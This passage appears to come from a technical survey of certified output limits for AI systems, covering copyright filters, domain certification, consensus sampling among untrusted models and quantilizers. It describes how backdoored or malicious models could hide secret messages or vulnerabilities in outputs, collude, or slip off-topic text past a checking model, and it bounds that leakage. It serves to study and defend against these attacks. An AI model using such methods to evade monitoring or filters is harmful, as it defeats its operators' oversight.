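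This does not contradict the theorem, because the overlap between the two models on this prompt is 2^−500, so the proven limit is 500 bits. The guaranteed limit depends on the prompt, and it can be useless for the prompts where copyright protection matters.

The operator can fix this for the rejection sampler by returning nothing after n failed draws. Each draw returns a given output y with probability at most 2^k p(y), so n draws return it with probability at most n·2^k p(y), whatever the prompt. With 16 draws, the limit rises from k to k + 4 bits. In Cohen's example, the modified sampler would return nothing, whereas the original would keep drawing forever.

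A limit that holds for every prompt applies to each answer separately, so Cohen's attack, which uses many slightly biased answers, still works. Anchored Decoding has the same weakness because each new prompt gets a new budget. The operator could set a single budget across all of a user's prompts, but a user could get around it by opening several accounts, and an honest user would eventually use it up and be left with only the safe model.

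Cohen's counterexamples use models built to leak, so he accepts that near access-freeness may protect users well in many natural settings. This offers some reassurance to a developer who trained the models in good faith, but it is less relevant if the risky model comes from someone the operator does not trust.

There is also experimental evidence against the rejection sampler. Cohen reports that Li, Shen and Kawaguchi attacked an image generator by repeating a prompt and keeping the result most similar to a target picture. With the picture's original caption, this raised the chance of a close copy from 0.40% to 13.64%. With prompts optimised for the attack, the chance rose from 8.52% to 77.36%. Their version of the sampler kept a fixed share of the outputs, those with the lowest log ratios, instead of using a fixed threshold, so the original theorem does not directly apply to it. Cohen still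 considers the results strong evidence of a weakness.

### Whether a divergence can stand for copyright

Some legal objections would remain even if every limit were small. In what Cohen calls the sharpest criticism, Lee, Cooper and Grimmelmann argue that the definition rests on a misunderstanding of the law, because a defendant who copied a work cannot escape liability by showing that they would otherwise have copied it from somewhere else. Cohen agrees that this defence fails, because a model trained on the work did have access to it. He thinks near access-freeness can help only by making similar outputs rare.

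Elkin-Koren, Hacohen, Livni and Moran argue that such limits are too strict because they also restrict lawful uses, such as repeating facts and ideas or quoting fairly. They also find the limits too lenient, since the model meant to be safe may still have seen a protected passage in reviews, parodies and unlicensed copies elsewhere in the data. Cohen replies that nobody proposed to replace copyright law with a formula, and that a sufficient condition for avoiding infringement may be too strict without being wrong. He takes the charge of leniency more seriously because it would undermine the guarantee. Even a fully licensed dataset may not be safe, because a licensed adaptation can contain passages that the model has no licence to reproduce.

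Vyas et al. leave open whether courts would accept their definition, and note that one number for a whole answer may be the wrong measure for long texts. A hundred copied words may be acceptable scattered over ten pages but not in a single paragraph. He et al. likewise say that their limit does not certify that an output is lawful.

Cohen's own proposal compares what a user would produce with two versions of a model, one trained with a work and one without it. He calls a user blameless if, for each protected work in the training data, they would be very unlikely to copy it when using a model trained without it. A training method is acceptable if such users are also unlikely to copy when using the model trained with those works. The proposal covers any number of prompts because it concerns what the user finally produces.

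Cohen proves that differentially private training meets this condition if each protected work's expression appears in at most one training item. Differential privacy adds noise during training so that no single item can change the probability of any result by much more than a factor of e^ε. If β is the user's chance of copying without access and the data draw on N protected works, the chance of copying with the real model is at most about e^ε·N·β.

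Because the limit is multiplied by N, β must be very small. With ε = 5 and 200,000 works, a user who accepts a 10% risk needs β to be about three in a billion. Cohen's own illustration uses a β of one in a million, for which the formula gives a limit above 1. He considers the method practical for fine-tuning on tens of thousands of items, where experts could check for shared passages, but not for training a large model from scratch. Nobody, including the user, can verify that a user is blameless. He therefore suggests that the provider should pay for any infringement if the copied work appears too often in the training data, which experts can check.

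## Keeping a chatbot on topic with a small in-domain model

A company that runs a chatbot for health questions does not want it to explain tax fraud, however cleverly a user asks. Training the model to refuse such requests helps, but users keep finding jailbreaks. In *Shh, Don't Say That! Domain Certification in LLMs*, Emde, Paren and colleagues (2025) prove upper limits on the probability of an off-topic answer to any prompt, including attacks that nobody has invented yet. They call this domain certification.

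The VALID algorithm adapts the rejection rule that Vyas and colleagues designed for near access-freeness. The untrusted component q is a capable general model. The trusted reference p, called the guide, is a small language model trained only on text from the permitted domain. The guide is too weak to answer questions itself. The system uses it only to score finished answers, and it never receives the user's prompt.

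### The rule and its bound

For a prompt x, VALID runs as follows:

1. The capable model draws a complete answer y, with probability q(y|x). Let N be the number of tokens in y.
2. The guide computes p(y), the probability of the same text with no prompt before it.
3. If log₂(q(y|x)/p(y)) is at most kN, the system returns y. Otherwise it draws again.
4. After T rejected answers, the system abstains.

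The threshold grows with the answer's length N because the total log ratio does too. In an example by Emde and colleagues, the capable model gives every token a probability of 0.1, while the guide gives 0.05 to on-topic tokens and 0.01 to off-topic ones. The log ratio is then 1 bit per token on topic and 3.3 bits per token off topic, so a threshold of k = 2 bits per token separates the two at any length. A fixed threshold of 15 bits would reject a 16-token on-topic answer and accept a 4-token off-topic one.

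The proof is the same as for the copyright filter with a limited number of draws. Any y that passes the test has q(y|x) of at most 2^(kN) p(y), and the system has at most T chances to return it, so

m(y|x) ≤ 2^(kN) · T · p(y).

With k = 2 and one attempt, a 20-token off-topic answer from the example has a probability of at most 2^40 · 0.01^20, or about 10^−28.

The prompt x does not appear on the right-hand side, so no prompt can raise the limit. If the guide took the prompt as input, the limit would contain p(y|x) instead, which a user could push close to 1 by including y in the prompt, as with near access-freeness.

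The obvious attack, telling the chatbot to repeat a sentence, also fails because the small model ignores the prompt. In an example from Emde and colleagues, a user wants the sentence "The cow drinks milk". Telling the chatbot to repeat it makes q(y|x) large, which raises the log ratio and leads to rejection. To get the sentence accepted, the user has to find a prompt that makes the chatbot less likely to write it.

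The proof holds for any q, including a tampered model, as long as the operator computes q(y|x) itself rather than relying on a remote machine's report.

### Tests in three domains

Emde and colleagues built three systems:

| Permitted domain | Capable model | Guide's parameters | Off-topic test texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shakespeare's plays | Gemma 2 2B | 34 million | Film reviews, an old Bible and other text |
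| Computer science news | Gemma 2 2B | 109 million | The same texts, and news on other subjects |
| Medical questions | Llama 3 8B | 184 million | Answers to general-knowledge questions |

With k set so that the rule wrongly rejected 10% of on-topic texts, the bound was below 10^−10 for 95% of the off-topic texts in each of the three domains. For 99% of the off-topic medical texts, the bound was also at least a million times lower than the probability Llama gave the text after its original question.

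This is partly because any particular long text is improbable. A model that gives each token a probability of 1/4 writes a given 128-token text with probability 10^−77. But under the certificate, the limit holds even when the prompt dictates the text word for word. It therefore offers protection against a user who wants the chatbot to produce one exact statement, such as a libel to screenshot.

A domain certificate of ε means that the bound is at most ε for every forbidden text. Nobody can list all forbidden texts, so Emde and colleagues use a finite test set and lower k until the highest bound in the set is at most ε. In the medical test, with one attempt per question, a certificate of 10^−5 meant rejecting 15% of on-topic texts. Allowing five attempts roughly halved false rejections for k above 2 and raises the bound only fivefold.

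They also measured the effect on PubMedQA, a benchmark of medical research questions. They counted an item as correct if Llama chose the right option and the rule accepted the benchmark's own written answer.

| Certificate | PubMedQA score |
|---|---|
| None | 73.4% |
| 10^−5 | 66.7% |
| 10^−10 | 47.7% |

The guide was trained on PubMedQA's training questions, so this is a favourable test. On medical and related questions from MMLU, a general knowledge exam, the score fell from 37.1% at a certificate of 1, which excludes nothing, to 14.1% at a certificate of 10^−10.

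The rule was also less accurate on answers that Llama wrote itself. With one attempt, the rule accepts an answer exactly when the bound is at least as high as the model's own probability for it. At the setting that rejected 10% of on-topic answers, the bound was at least 10^8 times that probability for a tenth of the off-topic answers, so the system would have returned them. It would have returned at most about 1% of the off-topic texts from existing datasets.

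### One text or the whole forbidden set

An operator rarely cares about one exact text, because advice on tax fraud can be worded in many ways. Emde and colleagues note that summing the bounds for all forbidden texts would limit the probability of producing any of them, but they consider the sum intractable and certify single texts instead.

In the paper's example of how to choose ε, a chatbot answers ten requests per second, and its operator can tolerate one answer from the forbidden test set per year. The paper recommends a certificate of about 10^−9. With 315 million requests a year, this limits each text in the set to an average of 0.3 appearances a year, but a set of 1,000 texts could still average 315 appearances in total. The certificate does not cover texts outside the set.

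For answers of a fixed length N, the sum has a simple form, because the factor 2^(kN) · T is the same for every text. If F is the set of forbidden answers of that length, then

m(F|x) ≤ 2^(kN) · T · p(F),

where p(F) is the probability that the guide, writing freely, produces a forbidden answer of that length. The bound is below 1 only if p(F) is below 2^(−kN)/T.

In the medical test, k = 5.35 best separated on-topic from off-topic texts, rejecting 99% of the off-topic texts and 1% of the on-topic ones. The table shows what the set bound requires at that setting with one attempt. When Emde and colleagues matched the lengths of on-topic and off-topic answers, they used answers of 15 to 38 tokens, but chatbots often write longer ones.

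| Answer length | p(F) must be below | Largest useful k if p(F) is 3 in a billion |
|---|---|---|
| 15 tokens | 7 × 10^−25 | 1.9 |
| 20 tokens | 6 × 10^−33 | 1.4 |
| 38 tokens | 6 × 10^−62 | 0.7 |
| 100 tokens | 10^−161 | 0.3 |

No test could confirm that a guide meets these requirements. If an operator drew a billion answers from the guide and found none forbidden, they could conclude with 95% confidence only that p(F) is below about 3 in a billion. The last column gives the k at which the bound reaches 1 for that value of p(F). Such low thresholds would probably reject many good answers, since the guide is a much weaker model than the one it checks. At k = 5.35, the set bound therefore provides no useful limit for answers of realistic length.

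These figures assume that k is in bits, because the factor 2^(kN) is correct only for base-2 logarithms. Emde and colleagues write "log" without giving a base. If they used natural logarithms, the factor should be e^(kN), and p(F) for 20-token answers would have to be below 3 × 10^−47. Their reported certificates would still be correct as long as they used the same base throughout.

A better proof could not tighten the set bound, because a malicious component can reach it. Suppose the component writes only forbidden answers, in the same proportions as the guide would, so that q(y|x) = p(y)/p(F). Every answer then has a log ratio of log₂(1/p(F)). If this is at most kN, the rule accepts all of them, and the chatbot is always off topic even though each answer stays within its certificate.

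An honest model could cause a similar failure because the threshold applies to the average over the whole answer. Suppose a user asks for a long explanation of asthma followed by a short tip on tax fraud. The model gives each token a probability of 1/4, while the guide gives each medical token 1/8 and each tax token one in four million. On their own, 20 tokens of tax advice have a log ratio of 400 bits, far above the 107 bits allowed at k = 5.35 bits per token. Putting 80 medical tokens in front raises the total to 480 bits and the limit to 535, so the rule accepts the answer. The bound on the probability of this exact text is still about 10^−44, but a vast number of other wordings would also satisfy the user. Emde and colleagues did not test mixed answers.

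Using one threshold for the whole answer would keep the limit from growing with the answer's length. *What Does a Copyright Budget Certify?* (2026) tried this for copyright protection, with up to 64 draws per prompt and a safe model that answered if all of them were rejected. The median log ratio of the risky model's answers was 169.6 nats. A threshold of 33 nats rejected every draw. At 83 nats, the system used the risky model on 26.8% of prompts, but the guarantee then allowed a text to be about 10^38 times as likely as under the safe model.

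Sampling can bound the probability of a whole set of answers, but only for one prompt at a time. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) computes confidence intervals for the probability that a model answers a given prompt harmfully. If none of 1,000 sampled answers is harmful, a standard 99% interval runs from 0 to about 0.5%. The interval covers every harmful wording, but an attacker can use a different prompt.

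### Answers the guide misjudges

Emde and colleagues name three weaknesses of the guide. The first arises because the guide ignores the prompt when it scores an answer. "Once a year" is a good answer to how often a tax report is due, and a tax chatbot's guide would score it highly. It would give the same score if the user had asked how often to shower. Training the capable model to repeat the subject of the question in its answer would reduce the problem.

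A user can also try to influence the guide through the answer. The prompt might tell the model to repeat a strange string of characters and then explain how to build a bomb, hoping the string makes the guide assign the explanation a higher probability. The bound still holds, because p(y) covers the complete answer including the string, but the user is searching for forbidden texts whose bound is unusually high. Emde and colleagues expect this to be difficult, since the user learns only whether the system accepted an answer and the guide was not trained on bomb-making instructions.

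A small guide may not be able to distinguish an answer from its opposite, because "Take this with food" and "Never take this with food" are both typical medical sentences. VALID can therefore keep a chatbot on medical subjects without ensuring that its advice is correct.

Zhang, Qian and colleagues tested this last weakness in *Improving LLM Domain Certification with Pretrained Guide Models* (2026). They reversed the correct answers in PubMedQA and had a language model write convincing explanations for the false ones. Given one true and one false answer, VALID's score identified the false one 80% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A 1-billion-parameter Llama model with no medical training did slightly better, at 84%.

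Medical framing also made off-topic content harder to detect. VALID rejected 94% of ordinary mathematics answers, but only 86% when the problems were written as medical stories, such as dosage calculations. False rejections of real medical answers rose from 6% to 17%, because Zhang and colleagues chose the best threshold separately for each test.

### Guides that start from a pretrained model

Zhang and colleagues propose replacing the guide with a pretrained language model. Their method, PRISM, fine-tunes Llama 3.2 1B on 20,000 medical answers and 20,000 answers on other subjects. One version, PRISM-GA, remains a language model and is trained to raise the probability of the medical answers and lower that of the others. Another version, PRISM-BC, is a classifier that gives each answer a single score for how medical it looks.

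They repeated the PubMedQA test with all three guides. Without a certificate, the capable model scored 72.5%.

| Guide | Score at 10^−5 | Score at 10^−10 |
|---|---|---|
| VALID | 31.8% | 0.4% |
| PRISM-GA | 65.5% | 45.1% |
| PRISM-BC | 72.4% | 72.4% |

VALID did much worse here than in the original paper, which reported 66.7% and 47.7%. A likely reason is that Zhang and colleagues used a broader set of forbidden answers, including real chatbot conversations. A certificate depends on the worst text in the set, so a broader set requires a smaller k. On another collection of chatbot conversations, VALID had to reject more than half of valid medical answers to reach any certificate below 1. A certificate is therefore hard to interpret without a description of the forbidden texts used to compute it.

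PRISM still ignores the prompt, so it accepts the same misplaced answers that VALID does. PRISM-BC gets strong results, but its use of classifier scores weakens the guarantee for the set of forbidden texts. The proof for a single text works with any positive score in place of p(y), as long as the score does not depend on the prompt. The set bound, however, adds up the scores of all forbidden texts. For a language model this sum is p(F), which is at most 1 and which an operator can estimate by sampling. The sum of a classifier's scores has no such limit. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens there are about 10^94 possible texts of 20 tokens, so even if each had a score of only 10^−40, the scores would add up to 10^54.

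## Combining several models when some may be untrusted

Domain certification needs one reference model that the operator trusts. An operator may instead have several capable models from different developers and believe that most are safe, without knowing which. *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI* (Kalai, Kalai and Zamir, 2025) proposes a way to combine such models that keeps the risk close to that of the safest ones.

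Consensus sampling is mainly meant to prevent harm that nobody can find by inspecting the output, such as a vulnerability hidden in a long program or a secret message encoded in an ordinary-looking picture. A model that hides a message has to favour outputs that carry it, so it gives them a much higher probability than other models do. Consensus sampling uses this difference in probability without examining the content.

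### The acceptance rule

Suppose there are k models, and the operator believes that at least s of them are safe. The operator also chooses R, the maximum number of attempts. For each prompt, consensus sampling runs as follows:

1. Pick one of the k models at random and draw a complete answer y from it.
2. Compute the probability that each of the k models gives to y.
3. Accept y with probability equal to the mean of the s smallest of these numbers divided by the mean of all k.
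4. After R rejections, abstain.

The rule always accepts an answer to which every model assigns the same probability, and it tends to reject an answer that only one model would generate. This also excludes good answers that only the best model could produce. Kalai and colleagues accept this drawback because a model that is much better than the others could also be the malicious one.

In the following example, models 1 and 2 are safe, model 3 always produces the unsafe output C, and s = 2.

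| Output | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | Mean of all three | Mean of the two smallest | Chance of acceptance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0 | 0.367 | 0.25 | 0.68 |
| B | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.300 | 0.20 | 0.67 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.333 | 0 | 0 |

Picking a model at random and returning its answer would give C a third of the time. Consensus sampling never returns C, because two of the three models assign it zero probability.

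With s = 3, the rule accepts every output, so it returns C a third of the time. With s = 1, it uses only the smallest probability, as in the two-model copyright construction, so a single model can block every answer. In the example, no output has a positive probability under all three models, so the system would always abstain.

### Why the risk stays close to that of the safest models

The probability of drawing y in one round is the mean of the k models' probabilities for y. Multiplying by the probability of accepting y cancels that mean and leaves g(y), the mean of the s smallest of those probabilities. The probability of returning y within R rounds is therefore at most R · g(y).

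Now take any set E of unsafe outputs and any group of s models. For each y, g(y) is at most the group's average probability for y, because no s of the k numbers have a smaller mean than the s smallest. Adding this up over all y in E gives

m(E) ≤ R · (average of p_i(E) over the group).

This holds for every group of s models, including the s with the lowest risk, and for every set E. The operator therefore does not have to know which models are safe or define "unsafe". If each safe model would plant a particular flaw once in a billion answers, ten rounds limit the combined system to planting it at most once in 100 million answers, whatever the other models do.

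The limit is useful only when the safe models' own risk is tiny. In a talk with the same title as the paper, Kalai (2025) gives the example of a model with perhaps a 5% chance of being jailbroken. A limit of ten times that risk gives little protection. A safe model should almost never hide messages or plant vulnerabilities, so the method works better against those dangers.

The method also protects better against backdoors than against jailbreaks. Kalai and colleagues point out that an attacker would have to plant the same backdoor in more than k − s models, whereas some jailbreak prompts already work on many models. If models 2 and 3 in the example both always produced C, the mean of the two smallest probabilities would be 0.5 for C and zero for A and B. The system would then return only C or nothing, even though one model is safe.

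### How often the system abstains

Each round accepts an output with probability Z, the sum of g(y) over all outputs y. The rounds are independent, so with R rounds the system abstains with probability (1 − Z)^R. In the example, Z = 0.25 + 0.20 = 0.45, so the system abstains 55% of the time with one round and about 9% with four.

A larger R reduces abstention but raises the risk limit. The exact probability of an unsafe output is g(E) · (1 − (1 − Z)^R)/Z, so the risk is never more than 1/Z times the average risk of the safest s models, however large R is. In the example, 1/Z is 2.2. Kalai and colleagues prove that no other rule improves on both abstention and the worst-case risk factor for the same set of distributions.

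An untrusted model can lower Z only to a point that depends on how much the safe models agree. With three models, two of them safe, the second-smallest probability for any output is at least the smaller of the two safe models' probabilities. Z is therefore at least half the overlap between the safe models. Models 1 and 2 overlap by 0.5 + 0.4 = 0.9, so model 3 cannot lower Z below 0.45. Z equals 0.45 if model 3 shares no outputs with them. If model 3 copied model 1 instead, Z would be 0.95.

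More generally, if the safe models are a majority, Z is at least their overlap divided by s. With two safe models out of three and an overlap of 0.2, Z is at least 0.1. The system therefore abstains at most 35% of the time after ten rounds and 4% after thirty, and the risk factor is at most 10 even after thirty rounds.

### What an untrusted model can still convey

An untrusted model can also influence which safe answer the system returns. A would make up 73% of the returned answers if model 3 always produced A, but only 36% if it always produced B. A malicious model could use such choices to send a message.

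Kalai and colleagues limit this influence by describing another procedure with exactly the same output distribution:

1. Draw R candidate answers from the average of the s safe models.
2. Go through them in order and accept each candidate with probability equal to the sum of its s smallest probabilities divided by the sum of its probabilities under the safe models.
3. Return the first accepted candidate, or abstain if there is none.

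The chance of returning y in a round is again g(y), because the safe models' average cancels. Running this procedure would require knowing which models are safe, but it shows how little the untrusted models can affect the answer. They have no part in writing the candidates and only help choose one of R candidates or none. That choice has R + 1 possible results, so it conveys at most log₂(R + 1) bits per answer. Kalai and colleagues prove the same limit for the mutual information between a secret message and the answer.

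The limit per answer is 1 bit with one round and 2.3 bits with four. Over a thousand answers, four rounds allow about 2,300 bits, or 290 bytes, which is enough for 34 credit card numbers of 20 digits each. A 256-bit encryption key could leak in 111 answers. These are upper limits. In the example with one round, if model 3 switches between copying model 1 and always producing C, depending on a secret bit, each answer conveys only about 0.24 bits. Most of that comes from how often the system abstains, so an operator who hides abstentions from outsiders also hides part of the signal.

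As with speculative decoding, the argument requires the reported probabilities to be true, so the operator has to run the weights and draw the samples with its own code. Otherwise, a vendor could use a hidden key to choose model 3's answers while reporting an ordinary model's probabilities.

### Two small experiments

Kalai and colleagues' first experiment used 64-bit strings instead of text. One safe source produced every string with equal probability, and the other made each bit a 1 with probability 0.52. The untrusted source set some of the bits, in positions determined by a key, to spell out a secret. The researchers counted a string as unsafe if it contained the secret, even by chance. They tested secrets of 1 to 16 bits and one to five rounds, with 20,000 trials per setting, so the 95% confidence intervals are at most about ±0.7 percentage points.

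In the simulations, longer secrets appeared less often and more rounds reduced abstention, as the theory predicts. The table shows the theoretical values for five rounds, assuming both safe sources are equally likely to produce the secret by chance.

| Secret length | Unsafe under a safe source | Unsafe when picking a source at random | Unsafe under consensus sampling | Abstention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
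| 1 bit | 50% | 67% | 70% | 0.2% |
| 4 bits | 6.3% | 38% | 13% | 4% |
| 8 bits | 0.4% | 34% | 0.8% | 6% |
| 16 bits | 0.002% | 33% | 0.003% | 6% |

For a 1-bit secret, consensus sampling does slightly worse than picking a source at random. The safe sources produce the secret half the time, so the rule treats it as normal. The rule also rejects many of the other strings because the untrusted source never produces them.

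The second experiment used Janus-Pro-7B, an open model that generates pictures as sequences of tokens. For each of 30 prompts, two sources sampled from the model normally. A third used a published method to encode a made-up 20-digit credit card number in the choice of tokens. A decoder recovered the number from all 150 of the third source's pictures, though they looked ordinary.

| Method | Abstained (95% interval) | Returned a picture with a hidden number (95% interval) |
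|---|---|---|
| Source picked at random | 0% (0 to 12) | 33% (17 to 53) |
| Consensus sampling, R = 1 | 37% (20 to 56) | 0% (0 to 12) |
| Consensus sampling, R = 2 | 23% (10 to 42) | 0% (0 to 12) |
| Consensus sampling, R = 3 | 10% (2 to 27) | 0% (0 to 12) |
| Consensus sampling, R = 4 | 0% (0 to 12) | 0% (0 to 12) |

The 33% follows from the set-up, since one source in three is unsafe. Thirty prompts are too few to rule out a failure rate of one in ten from the results alone.

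The adversary was also very simple. It was about as easy to expose as possible because, for a given prompt and key, it gave probability 1 to its own picture and 0 to every other. Kalai and colleagues describe the experiment as a sanity check, not a test against optimised attacks.

The test was just as easy with respect to overlap, because both ordinary sources were the same model and so overlapped completely. This made Z about 0.5, which predicts abstention rates of 50%, 25%, 12.5% and 6% for one to four rounds. All four predictions fall within the measured intervals. The experiment cannot show how often the system would abstain with models from different developers.

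### How little independent models share

Low overlap between models is the main obstacle to using consensus sampling for text. Two harmless models may have similar probabilities for most words but very different probabilities for a whole answer, because small differences multiply. Suppose one model has next-token probabilities of (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) at every position and another has (0.2, 0.3, 0.5). They share 70% of their probability at each token. The smaller of two numbers is never more than their geometric mean, and the geometric means at each position sum to 0.932, so the overlap for n tokens is at most 0.932^n. That is about 0.1% for 100 tokens and less than 10^−15 for 500. With a third model that shares nothing with either, the system would need more than 10^15 rounds on average to accept a 500-token answer.

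Models that are much more alike have the same problem when their outputs are longer. The two safe sources in the 64-bit experiment overlap by about 87%. With 1,000 bits they would overlap by about 53%, and with 10,000 bits by 5%.

Overlap may shrink somewhat more slowly in real text, since later words depend on earlier ones. Kalai and colleagues give the example of two models that prefer different punctuation. Once an answer has begun in one style, both models may continue in it, so the difference reduces overlap once instead of at every sentence. They still accept that overlap can be exponentially small in the length of an answer, and cite the earlier copyright experiments, in which even models trained in the same way had little overlap.

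Differences in sampling settings and serving software can reduce overlap further. In *Total Variation Distance Estimation in Autoregressive Models*, Price, Tian and colleagues (2026) give operators a way to estimate the overlap between two models. The operator draws answers from the two models equally often, computes |p₁(y) − p₂(y)|/(p₁(y) + p₂(y)) for each answer y, and averages the results. This estimates the total variation distance, which is one minus the overlap. With exact probabilities, 10,000 answers give a standard error of at most half a percentage point. That is precise enough to distinguish an overlap of 20% from one of 50%, but not an overlap of one in a thousand from one in a billion.

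Applying the consensus rule to one token at a time would avoid most abstentions but weaken the guarantee. If Z is 0.9 at every token and the system keeps drawing until it accepts, a bad token can become 1/0.9 times as likely as under the safe models' average. Over 100 tokens, these factors can multiply to about 38,000.

Models can also vote on each token. Ghitu and Wicker (2026), in *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation*, use voting to defend against poisoned training data. They split the data into separate portions, train a model on each, and output the token with the most votes. An attacker who changes one training item can corrupt only one model, which reduces the winning token's lead by at most two votes. A token that leads by 19 votes therefore still wins after changes to any nine items.

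Voting does not require the models to agree on the probabilities of long texts, but its certificates cover only short spans. For a model trained on human preferences, Ghitu and Wicker certify stretches of 8 tokens against any change. For an agent, they certify tool calls against specific harmful changes when an attacker has modified up to 0.5% of the data. In practical backdoor tests, voting reduced the attack success rate from 40–48% to below 6%. Running every model for every token takes a lot of compute, and the certificates apply to a single chosen output and do not guarantee that the output distribution is preserved.

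### Ways to raise overlap

The simplest option is to use consensus sampling where few answers are possible. For a yes-or-no decision, the output distributions of two sound models may well overlap a lot. Kalai and colleagues also suggest using it for chemical formulas and factual identifications, where a correct answer can vary little even if nobody knows it in advance.

For longer answers they propose steering all the models toward one canonical distribution, perhaps that of a small model that is too weak to plant a subtle flaw. They suggest several ways to use it:

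- **Hints.** Large models write short hints, and the small model writes the answer.
- **Gatekeeping.** Large models check whether the small model's answer is valid.
- **Conditioning.** The target is the small model's distribution restricted to valid answers, such as correct proofs of a theorem.
- **Training.** Developers train large models to give valid answers while staying close to the small model.

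None of these has been tested in an experiment yet. Hints could also carry instructions from an untrusted model to the small one, which might make the small model's answer unsafe. Conditioning on valid proofs gives a well-defined target, but a small model would rarely produce a valid proof by chance, so sampling from that target could take a very long time.

Models trained by different groups with different methods are less likely to share a flaw, but they are less likely to assign similar probabilities to the same answer. Training them all toward one small model increases this overlap but risks copying that model's flaws into all of them.

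The operator can instead loosen the acceptance rule by multiplying the chance of acceptance by 2^L and capping it at 1. This raises the risk limit by a factor of 2^L and allows up to about L more bits of leakage per answer. In the first example, setting L = 1 makes the system accept every A and B, which reduces abstention from 55% to 33% with one round, but the system still never returns C. For the two 500-token models above, an answer from one model is typically about 2^198 times less likely under the other, so L would have to be about 200 for the system to accept half of their answers. That would raise the risk limit by a factor of about 10^60.

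### Answering instead of abstaining

Cui, Fu and colleagues (2026) try to eliminate abstention in *Towards Provably Secure Generative AI*, which first appeared in December 2025. Their method, Reliable Consensus Sampling, begins with the same R rounds but records the rejected answers. If it rejects all R answers, it selects up to s of them that had the highest chances of acceptance. It then adds up the k − s largest probabilities that the models gave each selected answer and returns the answer with the largest sum.

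The last step is meant to stop malicious models from blocking a good answer by giving it a low probability, but it also lets a malicious model promote its own answer by giving it a high probability. In the first example, C has a probability of 1 under model 3, so it wins whenever it reaches the final selection.

| Rounds | Consensus sampling abstains | Consensus sampling returns C | Reliable Consensus Sampling returns C |
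|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55% | 0 | 33% |
| 4 | 9% | 0 | 4.4% |
| 10 | 0.25% | 0 | 0.013% |

With one round, the method has only one rejected answer to return, so it behaves exactly like picking a model at random.

The original risk limit therefore does not survive. The safe models never produce C, so R times their average risk is zero, but the new system does produce C. Cui and colleagues prove a weaker limit,

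m(E) ≤ R · (average risk of the safe models) + (1 − Z)^R · ρ,

where ρ is the probability that the final selection returns an unsafe answer. They argue that the second term becomes negligible as R grows. This requires an overlap that does not shrink toward zero, yet for long text Z can be so small that (1 − Z)^R stays close to 1 for any practical number of rounds.

The proof also requires a majority of the models to be safe and R to be no larger than the number of models. If Z is 0.01 and nothing is assumed about ρ, it takes 459 rounds to bring the second term below 1%, which requires at least 459 models. The limit is strong only when consensus sampling would hardly ever abstain, which is when an operator least needs the new method.

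Cui and colleagues tested it with simulated groups of models. They took output probabilities from three Qwen models on two sets of harmful requests and altered those probabilities to represent malicious models. They measured the safe rate, the share of all trials that returned an answer from a safe model. The last column below is the remainder after subtracting safe answers and abstentions from all trials.

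| Malicious models | Method | Safe rate | Abstention | Answer from a malicious model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A minority | Consensus sampling | 20.4% | 71.8% | 7.8% |
| A minority | Reliable Consensus Sampling | 82.9% | 0% | 17.1% |
| Colluding | Consensus sampling | 1.5% | 83.0% | 15.6% |
| Colluding | Reliable Consensus Sampling | 67.9% | 0% | 32.1% |

The new method returned far more answers from safe models, but it also returned about twice as many from malicious ones. The choice between methods depends on how bad an abstention is compared with an unsafe answer. Cui and colleagues argue that abstention is unacceptable in ordinary tasks such as mathematics or medical diagnosis, whereas an operator who fears a hidden vulnerability may prefer no answer.

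The safe rate also measures which model wrote an answer, not whether the answer was harmful. Consensus sampling may accept a malicious model's answer because the safe models would have written it with similar probability, and the method's guarantee allows this. The experiment therefore does not measure the risk that either theorem limits.

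## Policies limited by KL divergence, and quantilizers

Optimisation pushes a system toward whatever a reward function scores highly, and the reward function usually captures what the operator wants only imperfectly. A reward model trained on human ratings may give high scores to answers that the same people would dislike on a closer look. An operator can therefore trust a model before optimisation but not afterwards. A policy is the set of probabilities with which a system chooses its actions or answers. Here the trusted reference p is the original policy, m is the policy after optimisation, and the untrusted part is the reward r.

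### Quantilizers

Jessica Taylor proposed one way to limit the damage in 2015, when she was a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Her quantilizer does not choose the action with the highest reward. It chooses at random from the top fraction f of the reference distribution:

1. Rank all actions by reward.
2. Starting from the top, keep actions until their combined probability under p reaches f. If the last action would overshoot, keep only part of its probability.
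3. Draw one of the kept actions in proportion to the probability kept.

With p = (0.5, 0.3, 0.2), rewards of 0, 1 and 2 for A, B and C, and f = 0.4, the quantilizer keeps all of C's probability and two-thirds of B's, so m = (0, 0.5, 0.5).

A fully kept action x has probability p(x)/f under m, and any other action x has probability less than p(x)/f, so m(x) ≤ p(x)/f for every x. Summing over any event E gives m(E) ≤ p(E)/f. The maximum divergence of m from p is at most log₂(1/f) bits, or 6.6 bits for f = 1%. If the reference causes a catastrophe once in a million decisions, a 1% quantilizer causes one at most once in 10,000, even if the catastrophe has the highest reward.

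MIRI's *New paper* (2015) states the result in terms of costs. If a cost is never negative, its average under a 10% quantilizer is at most 10 times its average under p, and under a 1% quantilizer at most 100 times. Taylor also proved that no other policy with this guarantee earns a higher average reward. To keep the guarantee for every possible cost, a policy m must satisfy m(x) ≤ p(x)/f for each action x, because x might be the only action with a cost. Within these limits, a policy earns the most reward by giving the highest-ranked actions as much probability as allowed until the total reaches 1, which is what a quantilizer does.

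### Ten thousand decisions

The limit applies to one draw. An operator who needs many decisions can either quantilize each one separately or rank complete plans and quantilize once. The table gives the highest possible chance of at least one catastrophe when f = 1%.

| Method | One decision | 10,000 decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Reference alone | 1 in a million | 1% |
| Separate quantilization | 1 in 10,000 | 63% |
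| Quantilizing the whole plan | 1 in 10,000 | 99.5% |

Neither method gives useful protection here. Separate quantilization looks slightly better only because the table assumes that a single decision causes the harm. If the harm comes from a combination of decisions, the factor of 100 multiplies at every step and reaches 10^20,000 after 10,000 steps.

In an example from the forum discussion, a trading program buys or sells a share every minute, with equal probability under p. Another computer records the trades as ones and zeros and, after a million of them, runs the result as software. A 50% quantilizer applied to each trade can choose every bit, and so write any program, although no single trade is more than twice as likely as under p. Quantilizing the whole sequence at 50% would at most double the probability of any given program, which is originally 2^−1,000,000, but the system would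 then have to sample and rank plans for the entire period in advance.

### Objections to quantilizers

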